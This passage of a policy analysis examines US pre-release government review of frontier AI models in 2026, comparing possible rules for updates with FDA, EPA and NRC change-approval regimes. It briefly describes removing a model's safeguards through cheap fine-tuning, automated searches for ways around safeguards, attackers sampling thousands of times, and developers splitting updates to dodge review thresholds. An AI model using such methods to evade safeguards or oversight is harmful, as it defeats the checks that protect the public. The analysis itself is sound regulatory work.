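The voluntary framework that the June order required was ready by early August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but that the White House would not publish the final version. The framework itself is not classified, but the tests and the threshold for covering a model are.

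On August 4, officials met with more than ten companies at the White House to discuss its AI vetting plan. The plan would exempt models that anyone can download (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). According to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, only the companies at the meeting would learn the details, and some participants still weren't sure that the text was final. Just before the meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask what criteria it used to evaluate models and why it had restricted Anthropic's.

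The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

Officials have good reasons to keep some of this secret. Publishing a detailed hacking test could help hackers and let developers train their models to do well on it. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a simpler measure, based on computing power or ability, so developers know whether the review applies to them.

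If the government published the threshold, developers would know which models it wants to examine. They would still need to know the more important standard, which is what result would lead officials to object to a release.

### Is the review really voluntary?

The libertarian Cato Institute and the liberal Center for American Progress, which rarely agree about regulation, both concluded that the government was licensing AI models in practice. The Center for American Progress reached this conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

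Cato emphasizes the lack of rules. Neither Anthropic nor the public knew that the government might use export controls in this way, and officials justified the controls with what Anthropic described as verbal evidence. The FDA, by contrast, has to base a refusal on technical grounds tied to specific risks. Cato also worries that companies now expect retaliation if they decline a supposedly voluntary test.

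The Center for American Progress is more concerned about who has the power. It gives the example of an administration secretly letting only one political party use a new model before an election. Yet it accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, and it wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model. The government would have to disclose its reasons, the developer could challenge the restriction in court, and Congress might be able to overrule it.

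On the day the GPT-5.6 preview began, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) similarly argued that events had confirmed its earlier warning that testing under the June order would be involuntary.

The label fits Anthropic's case best, because the export controls were a binding order. OpenAI could legally have refused the government's request, but the request came less than two weeks after the government had shut down a rival's model, and no company could be confident that refusing was safe. The White House is right that no statute requires its permission, but that also means no statute sets a deadline for officials to answer.

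### Twenty-one days or forty-five

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed making early access compulsory. His *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would require developers to give the NSA's AI Security Center access to a frontier model at least 21 days before putting it on the market. The NSA would get the model, including its weights (the numbers that training produces), so it could run its own tests without sending them through the developer's servers. Warner's second bill would extend the access period to 45 days.

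The first bill would not let the NSA reject a model. After 21 days, the developer could sell it even if the testers had found something alarming or hadn't finished. A developer that skipped the review would get seven days' warning to withdraw the model and hand it over. After that, it would be fined at least $100,000 a day until it received security guidance from the NSA, so delays at the NSA could increase the total. A year of fines at the minimum rate would total $36.5 million, less than 2% of the $2 billion that the developer in the earlier example expected to earn.

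Forty-five days is longer than the average gap between Anthropic's recent leading models, which is about 41 days. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, then Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and, on June 9, Fable 5. Anthropic's *Newsroom* also lists the launch of a smaller model, Sonnet 5, around the time Fable returned. If each of these releases needed 45 days of government access, the NSA would nearly always have at least one Anthropic model to test, and often two.

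The releases wouldn't necessarily be 45 days late, because the NSA could work while the developer ran its own final tests. But if the developer changed the model during that time, the NSA would have to find out whether its results still applied.

How much a reviewer can learn in 21 or 45 days depends on the kind of test. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an older Nvidia chip to search automatically for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards. With 10,000 of those chips, the search would take about three days. Experiments with people can't be sped up in the same way.

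| Evaluation | Time needed | Fits in 21 days? | Fits in 45 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search for ways around safeguards | About 3 days on 10,000 chips | Yes | Yes |
| Further testing during the GPT-5.6 preview | 13 days | Yes | Yes |
| Biology trial with novices | 8 weeks in the laboratory | No | No |
| METR's study of AI research at Anthropic | 11 weeks | No | No |

The longer period would therefore give experts more time to attack the safeguards and repeat surprising results, but it would still be too short for the studies that come closest to measuring real harm. An agency could run those studies on its own schedule and use the latest results to judge each new model. But it would need evidence that results from one model apply to the next, which the biology trial could not provide.

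### A ten-month clock for a model that lasts five

Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every five months, and an agency takes ten months to approve each one, as the FDA does in a standard review.

| Month | Model the developer finishes | Model the agency approves | Best model customers can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | None | An older model |
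| 5 | B | None | An older model |
| 10 | C | A | A |
| 15 | D | B | B |
| 20 | E | C | C |

Customers would always be two models behind, but after the first ten months they would still get a new one every five months. Each model would be the developer's best one on sale for five months, just as it would be without a review. If all its competitors faced the same delay, the developer would lose much less than ten months' revenue, although it would wait longer to earn back the cost of training.

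If a foreign competitor didn't need approval, its newest model would compete with American models that were ten months old, and many customers would switch. Even without such a competitor, people defending computer networks would be using older models than criminals who had stolen or built a newer one.

If the agency received 30 submissions a year and took ten months to review each one, it would have an average of 25 models under review at any time, compared with two or three if each review took a month. If each developer finished a new model every five months, about half of those 25 would already have a successor.

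The value of a longer review depends on how many dangerous models it catches. In the earlier example, a model brings society $6 billion but has a 10 percent chance of causing $100 billion of damage. Suppose the $6 billion arrives evenly over ten months, after which a foreign rival makes the model obsolete. Releasing the model without a review has an expected loss of $4 billion. A one-month review that catches half of all dangerous models turns this into an expected gain of about $0.1 billion, and one that catches nine in ten raises the gain to about $3.9 billion. A perfect ten-month review would bring no gain, because the model would be obsolete by the time the agency approved it.

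## What happens when an approved product changes

The FDA can rely on a drug's trials only if the pills in the pharmacy match the pills in the trials. Carpenter and Ezell give another reason regulators need products to stay the same. When a new danger appears, officials have to know which products it affects. If one version of an AI model caused an accident, officials would have to find out whether the version that replaced it two months later had the same danger.

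Approved products change when factories replace machines or companies find new uses. The FDA, EPA and NRC could not repeat a full review every time, so all three have rules about which changes need one.

### Sorting changes to a drug

The FDA rule, eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*, sorts manufacturing changes by how much they could harm the drug. If a change has a "substantial potential" to harm the drug's quality, purity or potency, the company needs approval before it sells the changed product. If the potential is moderate, the company must usually give FDA 30 days' notice, during which FDA can require full approval. The company describes minor changes in its next annual report. It must assess the effects of every manufacturing change, even a minor one, before selling the changed product.

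If a company wants to use a different solvent to make a drug's active ingredient, it has to submit test results and wait before switching, because the solvent might leave new impurities in the pills. If it only replaces a mixing machine with another of the same design, it can go ahead and mention the replacement in its annual report.

Companies can also ask the FDA to approve a test protocol for a particular type of change, including which results would be acceptable. Changes of that type may then need less review.

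The rule is more lenient toward changes that make a drug safer to use. A company can generally strengthen a warning as soon as FDA receives its notice, but it needs approval to weaken one. An AI law could likewise let developers tighten a filter immediately but require approval before they loosen it.

### Changing a reactor without asking

Reactor operators have more freedom. Under eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* (10 CFR 50.59), an operator can change its plant without asking the NRC unless the change alters the technical specifications in its license or meets any of eight criteria. Four criteria apply when a change more than minimally increases the likelihood or consequences of an accident or an equipment malfunction. Two apply when it could cause a type of accident that nobody has analyzed or a malfunction with a new result. Another applies when it changes the design limits for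 the barriers that hold in radioactive material.

The last criterion covers departures from the approved method of analysis, so an operator can't make a change look safe by switching to a more lenient calculation. A similar rule for AI would stop a developer from replacing a hard test with an easy one just before an update.

For example, an operator might want to replace the old analog controls on two backup pumps with identical digital ones. The new controls break down less often, but a single software bug could stop both pumps at once. If the plant's safety analysis assumed that only one would fail, the operator needs a license amendment, even though the change is an improvement in most respects.

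The operator decides whether its change meets the criteria. It has to write down its reasons and, at least every 24 months, send the NRC a summary, so the NRC may first hear of a change long after the operator has made it.

This arrangement depends on operators checking their plants against their own safety analyses. In the 1990s, George Galatis, an engineer at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, complained that the plant routinely moved all of a reactor's hot fuel into a storage pool during refueling. The plant's safety analysis assumed that it would normally move only a third. The case drew attention to how plants used the change rule, and the NRC later announced that it was rewriting the rule (NRC, 1999). The old wording could require approval for any increase in risk, however small, and the new wording introduced the "more than minimal" test.

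### Amending a pesticide and reviewing it again

Pesticide companies have the least freedom to change an approved product. They must apply to EPA for almost any change to its composition, labeling or packaging, and under federal regulations they can't sell the modified product until the agency approves it. For some minor changes, such as adding a brand name, they only have to notify EPA, which normally screens the notification within 30 days.

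Suppose a company wants to add strawberries to the crops on its label. In the earlier example, a toddler could safely take in 0.12 milligrams of the pesticide a day. If apples and other approved foods already account for 0.09 milligrams and strawberries would add 0.04, the total would be 0.13, which is over the limit. Strawberries alone would be well under it, but EPA counts all the sources together, so the company might have to remove another crop from the label.

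EPA must also review every pesticide at least every 15 years, even if the company has changed nothing. For instance, in September 2026 it finished reviewing 4-CPA, which limits root growth in sprouting mung beans, and found no risks from the products on sale (Aidala, 2026, *EPA Announces the Availability of the Final 4-CPA Registration Review Decision*).

In the program's first 15 years, EPA imposed new restrictions on 70 percent of the conventional pesticides for which it reached an interim or final decision. It canceled some or all uses in 120 cases. An approval can therefore go out of date as scientists learn more, even if the product stays the same. For an AI model, this could happen when somebody publishes a new way around its safeguards.

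EPA has fallen behind on its reviews, though. It was supposed to finish 726 older cases by October 2022, and Congress extended the deadline to October 2026. In April 2026, the Center for Biological Diversity, which campaigns for stricter pesticide rules, counted only about 150 final decisions. The count excludes interim decisions, which EPA had made in most of the other cases. EPA lets pesticides stay on the market while their reviews are unfinished (EPA, 2022), so a company loses nothing when a review is late.

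### Approving updates in advance

FDA takes a different approach to medical devices that use AI, since their makers may want to update them often. A company can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the company will develop and test them, and assess their effects. If FDA authorizes the device with the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

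Suppose a company makes software that looks for collapsed lungs on X-rays, and plans to retrain it every three months on images from new types of scanner. The plan might require each new version to find at least 95 percent of the collapsed lungs in a fresh set of images, with false alarms on no more than 10 percent of healthy ones. A version that passes can go straight to hospitals. If the company wanted the software to find pneumonia too, it would need a new submission. The guidance includes a flowchart for deciding which changes need a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

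The IMDRF, a forum of national device regulators, supports these plans because slow reviews can keep useful updates from patients (IMDRF, 2026). The plans save time only if the company can predict what it will change and FDA can agree on what counts as a passing result. Even then, Lunde's study of AI devices suggests that the tests may measure the wrong thing, since a plan based on accuracy would not show whether patients are better off.

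Developers of frontier models could use such a plan to update their filters. The plan might require a new filter to block at least as many of 10,000 recorded attacks as the old one, plus some attacks the developer has not seen. A plan for further training would be harder to write, because developers often don't know in advance which abilities the training will improve, and there is no agreement on what score would be too dangerous.

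### Learner plates for medical AI

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, set up in 2025 by Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, has recommended giving new AI models permission in stages. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the commission found that current rules suit products that change little, and that it will become increasingly impractical for companies to identify every change before a product goes on sale.

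MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the proposed system to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision, and the model would get fuller authorization only after performing safely there. Monitoring would continue for as long as anyone used it. Newton's Tree, a company that monitors AI in British hospitals and would benefit from a monitoring requirement, told the MHRA that a system's performance can change once it is in routine use. The government had not yet responded to the recommendations when the commission published them in September 2026.

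For a frontier model, a supervised stage would be much better at revealing common mistakes than at revealing deliberate misuse, because hospitals or companies chosen for their reliability are unlikely to include anyone who wants to build a weapon. A model could therefore behave well throughout that stage and still be dangerous once the public could use it.

### Five ways a tested model can become riskier

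At least five things can make an AI model more dangerous after its evaluation.

An AI model's developer can train it further, which may add abilities or weaken its refusals. Customers can do this too if the developer lets them. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed most of the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. They also found that training on harmless examples could weaken a model's refusals somewhat.

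New tools and surrounding software can let the same model do more. A model that can only describe an attack on a computer network becomes more dangerous when someone connects it to software that can carry out the attack.

A developer can also loosen the model's safeguards, perhaps because customers complain that it refuses harmless requests.

More computing power can help an attacker even if the model doesn't change. Suppose a model writes a working attack program once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who tries 50 times has a 5 percent chance of seeing it succeed, while an attacker with enough computing power to try 5,000 times has a 99 percent chance. The attacker can then use a computer to pick out the program that works.

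Finally, the developer can release the model's weights. Anyone who downloads them can then make the other four changes, and the developer can't recall the copies.

| Change after testing | Nearest counterpart | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | A new way of making a drug's active ingredient | Well, if the developer does the training |
| New tools and software | New equipment in a reactor | Well for the developer's tools, poorly for those that customers add |
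| Weaker safeguards | A weaker warning on a drug label | Well |
| More computing power | Running a reactor above its licensed power | Partly, because customers can also pay for more attempts |
| Release of weights | None | |

The comparison with AI works best when the company that applied for approval also makes the change. A reactor operator controls its plant, but an AI developer may have millions of customers who connect its model to their own software. Doctors can likewise combine approved drugs in ways the FDA never reviewed. But Carpenter and Ezell point out that professional standards and the threat of lawsuits restrain doctors, and that similar institutions for AI are still at an early stage.

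The FDA, EPA and NRC can limit the damage from a mistaken approval by stopping sales or shutting down a plant. A regulator couldn't recall a model's weights once they were released, so it would have to get the decision right the first time. It would need to test the model without its safeguards and with more training, better tools and far more computing power than the developer normally provides. Researchers are trying to make models harder to modify, which would leave regulators less to test if it worked, but Carpenter and Ezell consider it an open question how far these methods can help.

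### Use before any sale

A review at the point of sale would also miss the risks of internal use that Helen Toner raised. A developer's staff may spend months using a new model to write code, run experiments and operate the company's computers before the company applies for approval.

The FDA, EPA and NRC all impose requirements before anything is sold. A drug company must submit its plans to the FDA and generally wait 30 days before giving a new drug to the first volunteer. A pesticide company usually needs a permit to test a new product on more than ten acres of land. A reactor operator needs a license before it loads fuel, even if it never sells any electricity. An AI law that covered only commercial release would be weaker than all three in this respect.

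Congress could instead require notice before a developer first uses a much more capable model internally. Officials could then ask about security and monitoring without having to approve every experiment. Anthropic's framework would address this through the six-monthly risk reports, which would have to cover any internal model substantially riskier than the ones on sale. A developer could still use such a model for several months before the public learned of it.

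### Two triggers and four updates

Under Anthropic's framework, a developer would publish a new system card when it put a model on general release that was materially more capable than its earlier ones in any of the four main risk categories. It would also publish one if the safeguards were materially weaker than those on an earlier model of similar or greater ability. Lawmakers could use the same two triggers to decide which updates require a new review.

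They would first have to define "materially". Suppose they define it as a rise of at least 10 percentage points in the model's score on a hacking test, or at least a doubling of the share of dangerous requests that get past the safeguards. A developer then makes four successive updates to an approved model. All the figures are invented.

| Version | Score, model alone | Score with its tools | Dangerous requests that get through | New review? |
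|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved model | 40% | 45% | 1% | |
| 1. Cheaper version | 38% | 43% | 1% | No |
| 2. More training on code | 52% | 58% | 1% | Yes, more capable |
| 3. Looser filter | 52% | 58% | 3% | Yes, weaker safeguards |
| 4. New hacking tools | 52% | 75% | 3% | Only if testers include the tools |

The triggers give sensible results for the first three updates. The cheaper version goes on sale without delay, and the looser filter gets a review even though the developer hasn't changed the model.

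The fourth update is the most dangerous, but a regulator that tests only the model would see no change. The NRC avoids this mistake by applying its rule to the whole plant, including the plant's procedures. An AI regulator would have to test the model with the tools and computing power that customers will get, and treat a major new tool as an update.

The two triggers also include nothing like the NRC's criteria for new kinds of accident. An update that created a danger outside the four categories would not need a review. A model that the developer offered only to selected partners would not need one either, because the framework's wording covers only general release.

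### Splitting an update into small steps

Developers might divide a large update into smaller ones that each stay below the threshold for review. In the example, the second update raised the score from 40 to 52 percent. The developer could instead release a version that scores 46 percent, then one that scores 52 a few weeks later. The framework's test is whether a developer's new model is "materially more capable than any covered model it has previously deployed". Each version beats the previous one by only six points, so neither needs a review.

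The framework's wording on safeguards is harder to evade. If a developer loosened its filter in several small steps, officials could still compare the latest version with the first, unless the model had also improved so much along the way that the two no longer had similar abilities.

Lawmakers could close most of this gap by requiring each update to be compared with the last version the agency reviewed. The version that scores 52 percent would then be 12 points above the approved model and would need a review. The same problem arises in drug trials. If each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the previous one, after several rounds a drug could win approval while being no better than a placebo.

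Under the NRC's rule, small increases in risk can still add up, even though the rule treats earlier changes as part of the plant and an operator must consider how a new change interacts with them. For radiation doses, guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2000 limits each change to a tenth of the remaining gap between the calculated dose and the legal limit. Even so, seven changes could use up more than half of the original gap. The EPA's single total for exposure from all foods is stricter, but it works because officials can add up milligrams. Nobody knows how to do the same for changes to an AI model, such as a better hacking score and a weaker filter.

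Small steps are also hard to measure. If two models each try 200 separate tasks and succeed about half the time, their scores could easily differ by up to ten points by chance. It would take about 4,800 tasks for each model to establish a difference of two points. Comparing an update with the last reviewed version helps here too, because the accumulated difference is larger and easier to detect.

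Congress could make deliberate splitting illegal, as it did with breaking up cash deposits to avoid the report banks must file on amounts above $10,000. But intent would be hard to prove, because developers have honest reasons to release improvements as soon as they are ready. Gradual releases can also be safer, since each one gives the developer a chance to notice a problem before the next.

A review at fixed intervals would catch whatever the triggers missed, and officials wouldn't have to prove a developer's motives. If reviews took place every six months, a developer could delay scrutiny by at most six months by splitting its updates. But that might still be longer than the model's commercial life, and a review wouldn't help if the developer had already released the weights.
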